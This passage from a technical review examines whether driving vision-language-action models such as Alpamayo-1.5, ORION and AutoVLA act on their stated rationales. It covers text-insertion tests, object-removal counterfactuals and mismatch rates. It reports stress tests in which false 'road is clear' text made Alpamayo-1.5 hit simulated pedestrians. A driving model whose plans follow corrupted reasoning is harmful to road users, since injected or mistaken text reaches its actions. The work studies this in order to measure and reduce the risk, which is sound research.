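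| Inserted sentence | Urban plan | Suburban plan | Driven, 2 s | Driven, 4 s | Driven, 5.9 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own, re-inserted | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.0 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Accelerate | +0.083 | +0.233 | −0.0 | +0.0 | +0.2 |
| Stop for the pedestrian | −0.346 | −0.334 | −1.6 | −7.7 | −14.9 |
| Stop for the car | −0.391 | −0.328 | −2.1 | −10.2 | −20.1 |

The effects on single plans are consistent but small. A path that falls 0.391 m short after two seconds corresponds to extra braking of about 0.2 m/s². Firm braking at 3 m/s² would shorten the path by 6 m, so the average plan only slightly follows the instruction to stop.

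In closed loop, the same sentence has a much larger effect. By 5.9 seconds, the car has travelled 20.1 m less than in the baseline run (95% confidence interval 17.1 to 23.0 m). At the simulation's top speed, it could have covered about 50 m in that time. The lost distances at the three checkpoints roughly match steady braking at a little over 1 m/s², about five times the rate inferred from the single plans.

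A likely reason is feedback through the ego history, which the open-loop test excludes because the car keeps following its baseline plan. The open-loop average also includes steps where the car may have been moving slowly anyway. Nguyen and colleagues don't separate these causes.

Inserting "accelerate" has no clear effect on the distance driven on the urban route, where the interval runs from −0.6 to +1.1 m. The suburban route gives better evidence of an effect. When Alpamayo-1.5 writes its own rationales there, it tends to get stuck, and the rationales mention speed bumps and animals that don't exist. It finished none of its four trials this way, but finished all four with "accelerate" inserted.

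Each open-loop effect is measured against what the model does with its own text. If that text already contains a warning about an imaginary speed bump, replacing it with "accelerate" removes a reason to slow down and adds one to speed up. This may be why "accelerate" lengthens the suburban path almost three times as much as the urban one.

Alpamayo-R1 responds in the same directions as Alpamayo-1.5, but more weakly. "Accelerate" lengthens its path by 0.051 m, while the pedestrian and car sentences shorten it by 0.043 m and 0.066 m. *VLADriveBench* calls these effects three to five times weaker than Alpamayo-1.5's, but the ratios of its urban averages are about 1.6 for "accelerate", 8 for the pedestrian sentence and 6 for the car sentence. The Uber group attributes the newer model's stronger effects to reinforcement learning, but the two models also differ in other ways. Alpamayo-R1 drove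 too erratically in CARLA for a clean closed-loop comparison.

### When the text says the road is clear and it isn't

Falsely reasoning that the road is clear is more dangerous than inventing an obstacle, which makes the car slow down unnecessarily. To test the more dangerous error, the experimenters placed an obstacle on the simulated road and, at every step, gave Alpamayo-1.5 the reasoning that the road was clear and it should accelerate. When the model used its own reasoning, it stopped for every obstacle in these trials.

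With the false text, the car driven by Alpamayo-1.5 hit a pedestrian standing near the curb in all four runs. When Nguyen and colleagues moved the pedestrian to the center of the lane, the car hit them in three of four runs. When a stopped car filled the lane, Alpamayo-1.5 still stopped despite the text. Nguyen and colleagues interpret this as a threshold of visual salience, above which the model follows the images instead of the text.

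The contrast between pedestrians and the car is probably not due to chance. If the seven collisions had fallen at random among the twelve runs, there would be only about a one in a hundred chance of all seven landing in the eight pedestrian runs. The difference between four collisions and three could easily be luck, so there's little evidence that moving the pedestrian made the images more persuasive. A stopped car and a pedestrian also differ in ways other than visibility. For instance, the model may have learned a stronger braking response to vehicles. A test of salience would have to vary the size or contrast of one kind of obstacle.

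The false text also appeared at every step, so the model could never write that it had seen the pedestrian. A natural error might last only a few steps before the rationale changes. But on the suburban route, Alpamayo-1.5 kept generating false text long enough to prevent it from finishing the drive.

In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on real recordings. They rendered a pedestrian or a stationary car into the camera images, in the path that the recorded car went on to drive, and scored the model's plans in open loop. They then paired the images containing the hazard with a rationale the model had written for the same scene without it. For a hazard two seconds ahead, the plans were less safe with this rationale than with one written with the hazard in view. An omission in the text can therefore make a plan more dangerous in real driving scenes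 too, even when the obstacle is visible.

However, Theodoridis and colleagues found that images showing the inserted obstacle accounted for more of the gain in safety than text about it did. They also tried the opposite combination, giving the model the original images and a rationale about the obstacle.

When the researchers replaced Alpamayo-1.5's rationale with a fixed instruction to accelerate or resume speed, the model produced more unsafe plans than when it wrote its own rationale. An instruction to come to an immediate full stop raised the share of plans without a collision by 6.9 to 15.3 percentage points, depending on the obstacle, but more than half of the plans still resulted in a collision. The gain may look small partly because the model's own rationale already called for slowing or stopping in most scenes with an inserted pedestrian. However, the remaining collisions show that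 the planned path follows even a correct instruction only weakly.

### How much comes from an unfamiliar simulator?

Both Alpamayo models learned to drive mainly from real camera images, so CARLA's rendered towns are unfamiliar to them. Nguyen and colleagues expect this to make the images less influential and the text more so, and therefore describe their effect sizes as upper bounds. This is reasonable, but they didn't measure the effects in a familiar setting. Unfamiliar images could also make an effect look smaller. If the model already slows for imaginary obstacles in CARLA, an inserted instruction to stop can't reduce its speed as much.

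The results on real recordings partly support the expectation, since the images outweighed the text there. In another test on 300 unedited scenes, Theodoridis and colleagues hid the rationale from Alpamayo-1.5's action expert while keeping the starting noise the same. The path moved by an average of 0.89 m over four seconds, compared with 0.68 m when they kept the text and changed only the noise. So the rationale contributes something in familiar scenes, though removing it can't show whether the path follows its meaning. Other studies find less influence. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026), for example, concludes that hazards named in Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning have little causal effect on its braking.

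*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) uses a closer simulation, running Alpamayo-1.5 in closed loop in AlpaSim on three-dimensional scenes that NVIDIA's software reconstructs from real drives. Repeating the Uber insertions there would test the upper-bound claim directly.

Nguyen and colleagues are more confident about the direction of the effects, which they attribute to how Alpamayo's action expert attends to the text. The directions found in CARLA are good evidence about Alpamayo-1.5 and weaker evidence about Alpamayo-R1, but they don't carry over to every model with this architecture. Alpamayo 2 has the same kind of connection between the text and the action expert, yet in tests by Theodoridis and colleagues, none of the fixed texts changed its collision-free rate by more than 2.6 percentage points.

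The small number of runs also limits the results. Alpamayo-1.5's main effects come from seven seeds on one route and five on another, and each obstacle test has four. Some of the open-loop effects have p-values below one in a hundred million because the results vary little between seeds. But a new seed doesn't change the road, so the p-values show that the effect recurs on the same street with the same sentence. They provide little evidence about whether it would occur on other streets, in other rain or traffic conditions, or with a differently worded instruction to stop.

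### The trade-off between faithfulness and robustness

Nguyen and colleagues draw a trade-off from the contrast between ORION and Alpamayo-1.5. A rationale helps to explain what the car does only if the plan follows it, but then errors in the rationale also reach the plan. If the plan ignores the rationale, those errors do no harm.

A strict definition of faithfulness makes the cost explicit. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, describe a fully faithful model as a chain in which each stage depends only on the one before it. Instead of p(*a* | *c*, *x*), the general scheme given earlier, the path then depends only on the last part of the rationale, the stated maneuver *c*ₖ:

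p(*a* | *c*ₖ)

This standard of faithfulness requires the path to turn right when an experimenter replaces "keep lane" with "turn right", whatever the images show. By this standard, Alpamayo-1.5 was faithful when it followed the false text and drove into the pedestrian, and unfaithful when it stopped for the car. Few people would want a car that followed the false text in both cases.

The harm from this trade-off depends on how often the rationale is wrong. In the benchmark's scenes with a pedestrian in the car's lane, Alpamayo-1.5's text left out the pedestrian about 24% of the time at distances of 10 to 20 m, and 14% of the time at less than 10 m. The text also described something that wasn't there in 17% to 19% of cases. These rates might well be lower on real images, but a planner that relied on the text alone would be dangerous at similar rates. Foutter and colleagues want the plan to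 follow the rationale, but they also ask that the rationale match the scene.

The Uber group suggests two ways to reduce the risk. A developer could detect invented content before it reaches the part of the model that plans the path, or limit the text's influence on safety-critical decisions. The second option makes the stated reason a less reliable explanation in the situations where an investigator would most want one. If the images can override the text near a pedestrian, a reader can no longer assume that the stated reason produced the maneuver.

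ORION is a poor example of loose coupling between reasoning and driving making a model safer. *VLADriveBench* says this coupling makes ORION robust to errors in its reasoning, but a repeated word in the reasoning cut its mean speed from 6.45 to 3.53 m/s, and a warning about a pedestrian made it drive faster. *VLADriveBench* didn't repeat the obstacle tests on ORION, so there's no evidence that it would stop for a pedestrian whose presence the text denies. ORION's plan doesn't follow the meaning of the rationale but still changes with its wording, so faulty text can affect the driving even though the text isn't a useful explanation of it.

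## Do the reasons and the plan change when the cited object is removed from the camera images?

Removing the object named in a rationale from the camera images tests whether that object affected the rationale or the plan. Text edits can't test this because they leave the images unchanged. Manalu and colleagues ran the removal test on Alpamayo-1.5, Alpamayo-R1 and AutoVLA, using driving events from PhysicalAI-AV. They built no removals for DriveLM, the only dataset on which they ran ORION, because most of its scenes lack a single removable object that a model would name as the reason for its maneuver.

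### One removal, step by step

In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 generated the reason "Nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side of our lane." The procedure for removing the object cited in a reason like this has six steps.

1. Extract the cited object ("the stopped truck") from the rationale and check that it is one physical thing that an editor could remove. A rationale that cites a bend in the road goes no further.
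2. Give the phrase to an object detector, which draws a box around the truck in the first frame from each camera that shows it.
3. Turn each box into a mask that covers the truck's pixels, and have a video model carry the mask through that camera's remaining frames. People then review the masks and correct them.
4. Have an image-editing model fill the masked area with a plausible version of the road and background behind the truck.
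5. Inspect the edited frames. Discard the scene if the truck is still visible, if something left behind identifies it, or if the repair is obvious.
6. Run the driving model on the edited frames, with the same ego history, text inputs and seed as before. It writes a new rationale and plans a new path.

The truck has to be removed from the images of all four cameras that the Alpamayo models use, because a truck still visible in one of them could lead to the same stated reason and planned path as before.

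### Four possible outcomes

The experimenters compare both outputs with the originals, which gives four combinations.

| Result of erasing the truck | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale drops the truck; path changes | The truck affected both the text and the plan | Whether the effect on the plan went through the text, and whether the new path does what the new text states |
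| Rationale drops the truck; path stays the same | The text tracks what the cameras show | Whether the truck had no part in the plan, or something else was enough to keep the plan as it was |
| Rationale still cites the truck; path changes | The truck affected the plan, but the text didn't depend on seeing it | Why the model still writes about a truck |
| Rationale still cites the truck; path stays the same | Neither output needed the truck's pixels | Whether the edit left traces that the model could still use |

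A change in both outputs looks like the best result for the model, but an image-driven plan would produce it too.

When the rationale changes but the path doesn't, whether the two still match depends on the new wording. If the new rationale is "nudge right due to the parked van", we would expect the same path, because only the reason for the maneuver has changed. If it is "keep lane" and the path still moves right, the text is wrong about the plan.

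Checking that the text no longer mentions a truck removed from the images is a fairly weak test, because a captioning program with no connection to the steering would also pass it. This kind of grounding shows that the text describes what is in the images, but not that the truck caused the model to move over.

### The KAIST removals

To choose a method for removing objects from the images, Manalu and colleagues had five annotators rate the output of three methods on a five-point scale. The annotators rated realism, removal of the object, removal of its visual effects such as shadows and reflections, and preservation of the rest of the image. ObjectClear averaged 4.61, RORem 3.65 and DiffuEraser 3.40. ObjectClear led RORem most on removing visual effects (4.67 against 3.44), probably because it can edit outside the object's mask.

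ObjectClear removed 157 objects cited by Alpamayo-1.5, 164 cited by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 cited by AutoVLA. The sets differ because the models often cite different things in the same scene. Each removal took an average of eight or nine masks for the Alpamayo models and about five for AutoVLA, because AutoVLA uses fewer cameras.

Manalu and colleagues read every new rationale and found none that still treated the removed object as present. The results for the planned paths were mixed. After a truck was erased from one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 reversed its stated direction, writing "Nudge left due to the vehicle entering from the right", but its planned path stayed about the same.

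They assess the path results only by inspection. They define a distance between the paths before and after removal and state that they report it relative to camera blanking, but they publish no such figures. They found that the new path did not always carry out the new maneuver, but they did not count the failures, which could have occurred for a few or most of the 157 objects. The truck scene therefore shows that the mismatch happens in Alpamayo-1.5, but not how common it is.

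Manalu and colleagues also report no counterpart to the paraphrase control. Filling in part of an image may slightly shift the planned path whichever object is removed. Removing a similar-sized object that the rationale doesn't mention would measure this effect.

### Removing every object, cited or not

A rationale can also mislead by omission. If the car slows mainly for a van that the text never mentions, removing the cited pedestrian won't reveal the van's influence. In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) removed every detected object in turn, which could reveal unmentioned causes.

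The Counter-nuScenes dataset has 3,062 pairs of original and edited images from 210 nuScenes scenes. For each scene, the researchers chose the frame with the most visible objects and erased one object at a time with Google's Gemini image editor. They ran Alpamayo-R1 on each image, averaged several of its sampled paths, and measured the average distance between the mean paths before and after removal.

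| Removed object | Number | Mean shift | Middle half of shifts | Scenes where it had the largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 47 | 0.663 m | 0.085–0.763 m | 9 |
| Truck | 183 | 0.505 m | 0.089–0.703 m | 30 |
| Traffic light | 531 | 0.482 m | 0.071–0.624 m | 41 |
| Person | 604 | 0.458 m | 0.059–0.643 m | 48 |
| Car | 1,566 | 0.348 m | 0.054–0.393 m | 78 |

Most removals barely changed the plan, but a few changed it a lot, with the largest shift, 7.8 m, coming from removing a car. Removing traffic lights had more effect than removing cars, which is reassuring because traffic lights take up much less of the image. Some individual results were odd. In one scene, removing a tennis racket had the largest effect, and in another, removing a pedestrian who had already crossed had more effect than removing one stepping into the car's path.

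The rankings within scenes are also unstable. Panda and colleagues repeated the experiment with three random seeds, and only 5.7% of objects kept the same rank. Of the objects in a scene's top three, 39.7% stayed there. They conclude that the model rarely relies on a single object and instead combines cues from the whole scene.

Sampling noise could explain much of this instability. In the ReactBench-AD tests described earlier, changing only the starting noise moved Alpamayo-1.5's path by 0.68 m. Averaging several paths reduces this noise, but Panda and colleagues don't report how far their averages move when the image stays the same. Removing an object brought the model's best path closer to the human driver's in 49.3% of cases, which is also about what we would expect if many of the shifts were random.

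Object size complicates the comparison between classes. The object with the largest effect in a scene covered 38,706 pixels on average, and the object with the second-largest effect covered 13,932. A bus may matter more to driving than a car, but erasing it also replaces more of the image with invented content. Erasing an equally large patch of empty road or wall would help show whether the effect comes from the object itself or from the amount of image replaced.

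Panda and colleagues also blanked every camera but the front one and gave the model a single still image, although it normally receives several frames from four cameras. This ensures that the removed object doesn't appear in another view or an earlier frame, but the model may behave differently with its full inputs.

They also compared the network's internal activity before and after each removal. In about 17% of cases, which they call "silent", activity at the language model's last position, where the text ends and the action expert takes over, changed less than the median, while the accuracy of the path changed more than the median. Since the action expert can also read the stored results for the image, an object can affect the path without changing the activity at that position much.

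Counter-nuScenes doesn't compare these effects with the rationales, so it doesn't show how often the text omits an important cause. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) has a score that could make this comparison. The score correlates how much removing an object changes a model's answer probabilities with whether the explanation mentions the object. Across eight open-source models that answer general questions about images, explanations written after the answer mentioned the decisive objects more consistently than reasoning written before it. A driving version of the score could measure the change in the planned path instead of the answer probabilities.

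### Can attention replace removal?

Removing objects is slow because each removal requires another run of the model. A faster method is to read the network's attention weights, the numbers that determine how much each input contributes to an internal calculation. Jinkyu Kim and colleagues used attention in 2018 to try to tie explanations to the controller. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (Lusvarghi and Gozalvez, 2026) tested whether attention picks out the same objects as removal does.

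Their planner, PlanT 2.0, drives in CARLA. It receives a map, a route, a speed limit and a list of boxes marking nearby objects. It uses no camera images and writes no rationale. To remove a car, the experimenters delete its box from the list, which leaves no shadow and requires no invented background. They did this for every object in more than 80,000 scenes and scored each one by

*R* = max(Δ*v* / 2.0 m/s, ADE / 1.5 m)

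where Δ*v* is the change in planned speed and ADE is the shift in the planned path. An object counts as relevant if *R* is above 1. If removing a slow car raises the planned speed by 3 m/s and moves the path by 0.3 m, *R* is the larger of 1.5 and 0.2, so the car is relevant.

PlanT's plan changes slightly when the same boxes appear in a different order, and 99% of those changes fall below the two divisors. Using these divisors keeps such noise from being counted as an effect, which Counter-nuScenes can't rule out. It also means that an object counts as irrelevant even if removing it changes the speed by 1.9 m/s.

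Lusvarghi and Gozalvez tried three ways of combining PlanT's attention weights. The most sensitive method adds up the weights across the whole network. In scenes with one relevant object, its most inclusive setting found that object 98.3% of the time on straight roads with one lane in each direction, and about 85% of the time near intersections. When there were two relevant objects, it found just under half of them. A stricter setting reduced false alarms but still produced many. When it flagged a single object on a straight road, that object was relevant 25% to 28% of the time, compared with about half the time near intersections.

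The method tends to flag the vehicle directly ahead, even when a different vehicle matters more. In one intersection scene, it flagged a car that was leaving the junction and missed one crossing the planned path. If we used attention to check rationales, those that cite the vehicle ahead would often seem correct whether or not that vehicle affected the plan. These results come from one planner with an unusually simple input, so attention may work better or worse in a driving VLA, but removing the cited object is the safer standard.

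### Turning an explanation into its own test

The KAIST procedure takes one object from each rationale. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, developed a more general version at Mercedes-Benz. They ask a vision-language model a question about an image, then ask it to explain its answer. A separate language model lists the visual features that the explanation cites, and an image editor changes each one. The vision-language model then answers the same question about each edited image.

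A judge, also a language model, gives two marks for each feature. PCS is 1 if the new answer fits the edit, and NCC is 1 if the new explanation acknowledges it. Otherwise the mark is 0. For *k* cited features, the consistency score is

CCS = (1/*k*) Σ PCSᵢ · NCCᵢ

Suppose an explanation cites three features. Editing the first changes both the answer and the explanation, editing the second changes only the answer, and editing the third changes neither. The products are 1, 0 and 0, so the score is their average, 1/3.

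On 120 everyday questions unrelated to driving, five models scored between 0.435 (Llama 3.2 Vision) and 0.674 (Gemini 2.5 Flash). When Ding and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Qwen3-235B as judge and feature extractor, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell to 0.555, a drop about as large as its lead over the next-best model. Changing the image editor moved the score by no more than 0.03.

*EDCT-Bench* (Ding, Vasa and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, adds 80 driving questions from DriveLM that use only the front camera. An automatic check now measures how much each edit changed the target and the rest of the image. The check still accepts edits that alter almost 30% of the pixels outside the target, so some may change more than the cited feature. The scores matched human judgment in 83 of the 88 cases where two annotators agreed.

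On the driving questions, six models scored between 0.47 and 0.65, so even the best model failed about a third of the tests. The ranking is unreliable because the confidence intervals are more than 0.2 wide. Across all the questions, models were more likely to give a suitable new answer than a suitable new explanation. Some gave the right answer for the edited image but still cited evidence that was no longer in it.

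This is a much worse result than the KAIST finding that every new rationale dropped the removed object, but the tests differ in difficulty. Manalu and colleagues checked only whether the text still relied on an object that had been removed. Ding and colleagues often changed only a color or shape, chose questions that were sensitive to such changes, and counted a wrong answer as a failure even if the explanation was sound. The models also differ, and none in *EDCT-Bench* plans a path. So the uniform KAIST result might not hold if the truck became a van instead of disappearing.

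### Evidence that survives the removal

An unchanged rationale or path counts against the model only if the edit removed the evidence of the object. A truck's shadow or the glare of its brake lights on a wet road can still reveal the truck after its pixels are gone. Manalu and colleagues discarded scenes for this reason, including some in which a vehicle had disappeared but its taillight glare remained. Panda and colleagues edited only the pixels inside the object's mask, so shadows outside it probably remained in many of their images.

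Other road users' behavior can also be evidence of the removed object. If an edit removes a pedestrian from a crosswalk but leaves a car waiting there in the next lane, a good driver would suspect that someone is crossing. A model that slows for this reason is still using the camera images.

The ego history can reveal even more about the erased object, since it still records any braking for it. According to Panda and colleagues, Alpamayo receives 1.6 seconds of the car's past motion. If the human driver had been braking for the pedestrian at 2 m/s² throughout, a car that started at 10 m/s would have slowed to 6.8 m/s. Experimenters could avoid the problem by choosing moments before the driver reacted, or by replaying the scene in a simulator without the object so that the history contains no braking for it.

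In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) measured how much the image, route command and ego history each affect the internal features of a planner that uses one camera and no language. They combined 9,000 images with three route commands and two ego histories. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features, the ego history alone for 24.0%, and the image in combination with the other inputs for another 18.5%. These shares would change with a different choice of histories, but this planner clearly doesn't plan from the image alone.

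### Two causes that each suffice

Suppose a pedestrian is on the crosswalk and the light is red. If only one of them is removed, the car should still stop for the other, so neither removal shows an effect even if the model responds correctly to both. Panda and colleagues describe a similar case, with a person on the crosswalk and two red signals, as a basic limit of removing one object at a time.

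Removing both causes together would reveal their effect. Counter-nuScenes averages about 15 objects per scene, which gives 15 single removals but 105 pairs. An experimenter would therefore have to choose the plausible pairs. Ding and colleagues partly address this by making edits in sequence. In one driving example, they turn a red light green and then also replace a car in the intersection with a bicycle.

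The 2025 version of the test required the output to change when a feature cited as decisive was altered. The 2026 version accepts an unchanged answer if the remaining evidence still supports it and the new explanation no longer cites what was removed. For example, if a pedestrian is removed from a scene with a red light, the model can replace "stop for the pedestrian" with "stop for the red light", and the planned path should stay the same.

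Removing one object at a time does identify both objects as relevant when the plan depends on both being present. In one of Lusvarghi and Gozalvez's scenes, two slow vehicles side by side block both lanes. Removing either one opens a lane and changes the plan.

Redundant causes can't explain the KAIST truck scene, because the new rationale was for a nudge in the opposite direction. At most, the two nudges may have been too small to make the paths look different.

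### Changing an object instead of removing it

It isn't always clear what a car should do once an object is gone. Slowing down can be sensible at an intersection without a traffic light, so removing a red light isn't equivalent to turning it green. Panda and colleagues found that removing a red light moved Alpamayo's path by 0.758 m on average, compared with 0.229 m for a green one, but they could determine the color of only 119 of the 531 lights. The larger shift also doesn't show whether the new paths were appropriate. Turning the light from red to green, with nothing else in the way, makes the expected change obvious.

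Gagvani and colleagues made the reverse edit, turning green lights red while holding the ego history fixed. In the scene they illustrate, the planned path changed from driving forward to a full stop. In another, adding a stop sign shortened the path. These are selected examples without an overall rate, and they warn that imperfect edits may confound their analysis of the planner's features. Still, adding a reason to stop has an advantage over removing one, because the ego history shows the car driving on and so can't explain why the planner stopped.

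*SparseWAM* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed lead vehicles and inserted pedestrians, and also changed the weather and lighting in ways that left the right decision the same. The planner's internal representation of the scene responded strongly to the vehicle and pedestrian edits and much less to the weather and lighting edits. Edits that don't change the right decision could serve as the missing control for object removal.

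Inserting an object into an image is harder to do well than removing one. In *TrafficImag* (2026), a benchmark of edited roadside scenes, GPT Image 2 succeeded in 90.0% of vehicle removals but 76.7% of insertions. An inserted vehicle needs the right lane, heading, size, lighting and contact with the ground. Changing the color of a traffic light avoids most of these problems.

Neither Gagvani's nor Yang's planner writes a rationale, and the models in *EDCT-Bench* explain their answers but don't drive. *CausalDriveBench* compares answers with planned paths, but it describes the changed scene to the model in words. The ReactBench-AD tests, which add pedestrians and stationary cars, come closest to a full alteration test. When Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it should slow or stop for an added pedestrian, nothing in the ego history called for slowing or stopping, because the recorded car had driven straight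 through that spot.

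## How often does the plan contradict the stated maneuver?

When Manalu and colleagues erased a truck from one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 reversed the direction stated in its rationale but kept about the same path. Several groups have measured how often such mismatches occur in unedited outputs.

Published mismatch rates range from zero in some scenes to more than 80% of frames. Much of this variation seems to come from the rules used to convert the stated maneuver and the planned coordinates into comparable labels, so a rate means little unless the reader knows which rules were used.

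### Which side the path ends on

Manalu and colleagues compared stated and planned directions in unedited outputs. They reused the labels Qwen had assigned for the text edits and kept only the scenes whose rationale specifies going left or right. They counted a scene as a match if the last point of the planned path was on the stated side.

| Model and scenes | Path ends on the stated side | Share | Median gap between "left" and "right" end points |
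|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 92.6% | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89.2% | not reported |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 48.8% | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 45.8% | 0.01 m |

ORION committed to a side too rarely to give a result. Both Alpamayo models score about as well as a coin toss, so by this measure their paths are unrelated to their text. For Alpamayo-1.5, chance would give 77 or 78 matches, plus or minus about 6, so its 71 matches don't suggest that the path tends to go against the text.

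In the truck scene, the road is the same before and after the removal, so if the path really didn't change, at least one of the two opposite directions misdescribes it. In an unedited scene, the model wrote "Nudge to the right to clear the construction barricades", which Manalu and colleagues present as a rationale that doesn't reflect the decision behind the path. This scene has no second output to compare, so their judgment depends on how the path runs relative to the lane.

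### A nudge on a curved road

Road geometry may explain much of the near-chance result. This is an inference from how the measure works, not a published criticism. "Nudge right" describes a movement relative to the lane, but the measure judges whether the end point is left or right relative to the car's position and heading when it made the plan. On a left-hand curve, a plan can move the car right within its lane and still end on the left.

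A car that follows a curve of radius *R* for a distance *s* ends up about *s*²/2*R* to the side of its initial heading. At 10 m/s, an Alpamayo path is 64 m long. On a right-hand bend with a radius of 500 m, following the lane alone puts the end point 64²/1000 ≈ 4.1 m to the right. If the car also nudges 1 m to the left, as stated in its rationale, it still ends about 3 m to the right, and the test counts this as a contradiction. A bend with a radius of 2 km, which most drivers would call straight, is enough to cancel the nudge, as is an initial heading that differs from the lane's direction by one degree.

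*Drive the Thoughts*, a University of Virginia paper from August 2026, contains a real example of a path that the KAIST rule would count as a contradiction even though it matches the stated maneuver. Alpamayo-1.5 generated the text "Nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane", and its path ended 6.58 m to the right of the car's initial heading because the lane bends right. Relative to the lane's center, the car moved left, from 0.96 m on the right to 0.54 m on the left.

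Looking only at the last point can also miss a nudge, because a car that moves over for a parked truck may pass it and return to the center of the lane within 6.4 seconds.

These errors are less likely to affect AutoVLA. Its "left" and "right" paths end about 7 m apart, which suggests that many of them are turns at junctions, and a gentle bend can't reverse the sign of a turn. Comparing AutoVLA with the Alpamayo models may therefore partly mean comparing turns with nudges.

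Road curves don't fully explain the Alpamayo models' results. If roads bend left and right equally often in both the left-nudge and right-nudge groups, the bends scatter the end points but leave the groups separated. Consistent nudges of half a metre should put the group medians about 1 m apart, and the measured gap for Alpamayo-1.5 is 0.01 m. However, if the end points have a standard deviation of 5 m, chance alone can shift the gap between two groups of this size by about 2 m in either direction, which could hide nudges of the expected size. Measuring each path's largest offset from the lane center would give a clearer answer.

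### An instruction that both outputs can copy

AutoVLA's high score raises a different doubt because its input includes a driving instruction. Manalu and colleagues constructed such instructions for the PhysicalAI-AV scenes as well. If a network copies the instruction into its rationale and also steers by it, its rationale and path will match nearly every time, even when the path doesn't depend on the rationale.

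The text edits fit this explanation. Mistakes inserted into AutoVLA's reasoning, some of which swap left and right, moved the end of its DriveLM path by 0.394 m more than a paraphrase did. That is small compared with the 7 m between its "left" and "right" paths, even allowing for edits that changed only the speed. Counting matches only in scenes where the rationale and the instruction disagree would test the explanation. So would supplying a wrong instruction and checking whether both outputs follow it.

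### Turning speed statements into sets of actions

*VLADriveBench* compares speeds instead of directions. Language is ambiguous here too, because "maintain speed" can mean holding 8 m/s or getting back up to speed after a near-stop. The benchmark therefore assigns one set of acceptable actions to the stated maneuver and another to the plan, and counts a match if the sets overlap.

Three language models classify each rationale by majority vote. Their labels for the stated action agreed almost perfectly with a person's on 200 samples. The car's current speed then determines which actions fit the statement.

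| Stated intent | At 1 m/s or less | Between 1 and 5 m/s | At 5 m/s or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintain speed | accelerate | accelerate | maintain, accelerate |
| Accelerate | accelerate | accelerate | accelerate, maintain |
| Slow down or stop | decelerate, maintain | decelerate | decelerate |

"Keep your distance" follows the "maintain" row if the car is more than two seconds from a collision with the vehicle ahead, and the "slow down" row otherwise.

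To classify the plan, the benchmark compares the current speed with the target speed that the car's controller derives from the path. Above 1 m/s, a change of more than 10% counts only as accelerating or decelerating. A smaller increase counts as both accelerating and "maintain", and a smaller decrease counts as both decelerating and "maintain".

Suppose the car is moving at 3 m/s and the stated maneuver is to slow down. A target speed of 2.8 m/s gives the set "maintain, decelerate", which overlaps with the stated maneuver, while a target of 3.1 m/s gives "maintain, accelerate", which doesn't. A 0.3 m/s difference in target speed can turn a match into a contradiction.

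The benchmark then averages over each metre of road instead of each moment in time, so a long wait at a red light doesn't dominate the result. The table gives the percentage of matches at more than 20 m, 10 to 20 m, and less than 10 m from the relevant object.

| Scene | Alpamayo-1.5 | Alpamayo-R1 | ORION |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car stopped in the lane ahead | 96 / 13 / – | 87 / 64 / – | 100 / 92 / 90 |
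| Person crossing the road | 94 / 56 / 47 | 91 / 59 / 40 | 100 / 94 / 92 |
| Person in the car's own lane | 100 / 99 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 99 / 82 / 79 |
| Stop sign | 91 / 100 / 95 | 80 / 92 / 59 | 91 / 74 / 76 |
| Red light | 73 / 67 / 96 | 72 / 84 / 87 | 87 / 83 / 77 |

Agreement between ORION's plan and its stated maneuver ranges from 74% to 100% across all scenes and distances. For the Alpamayo models, agreement often drops as the vehicle approaches an object, falling to 40% for Alpamayo-R1 with nearby crossing pedestrians.

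*VLADriveBench* attributes the decline to timing. The Alpamayo models brake early and reach a crawl well before the object, while the text still calls for slowing. At that point, "slow down" is late but hardly false. The rules already accept "slow down" for a car that holds its speed at 1 m/s or less, so this explanation best fits a car moving at a few metres per second.

Results for speeds between 2 and 4 m/s show how much the scoring matters. In that range, the main label for the Alpamayo plans was "maintain" in all but one of about 4,500 measurements, whether the text said to accelerate or to slow down. The plans matched the text only on the second, weaker label. ORION's plan sped up in 1,357 of the 1,429 measurements where its text said to accelerate, and slowed in 181 of the 224 where its text said to slow down.

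That contrast may partly reflect the two model families' different controllers. If the target speed for the Alpamayo models is set only one control step (a tenth of a second) ahead, a 10% drop from 3 m/s requires braking at 3 m/s², so gentle braking would always register as "maintain". The benchmark computes the target from several future points on the path, which reduces noise, but the two controllers' targets may still not be equally far ahead.

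### When the text contradicts itself

Comparing the plan with a stated action assumes that the text is consistent with itself. In a manual check of 126 of ORION's three-part rationales, *VLADriveBench* found real contradictions between the parts in 14.3% (95% confidence interval 9.2% to 21.5%). The rate was below 0.2% for the Alpamayo models, but their rationales are single sentences, which leave less room for contradiction.

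The braking-step rationale that the experimenters inserted into ORION mentions a stationary car ahead, then justifies keeping speed by "the absence of other vehicles and pedestrians". A plan that keeps speed matches the decision in this rationale, but it is hard to say whether it matches the rationale as a whole.

*VLADriveBench* describes Alpamayo's text as switching between turning left and turning right at consecutive steps. If the path changes more smoothly than the text, some mismatches between the two are unavoidable, even when each sentence makes sense on its own.

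### MindDrive's 83.5%

MindDrive, a later model from the group that built ORION, has the highest overall mismatch rate. It outputs its speed decision as one of seven tokens, such as "stop", "slow down" or "maintain moderate speed". *Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) compared these tokens with MindDrive's planned paths on 219 simulated routes, sampling two frames per second, or 24,317 frames in total.

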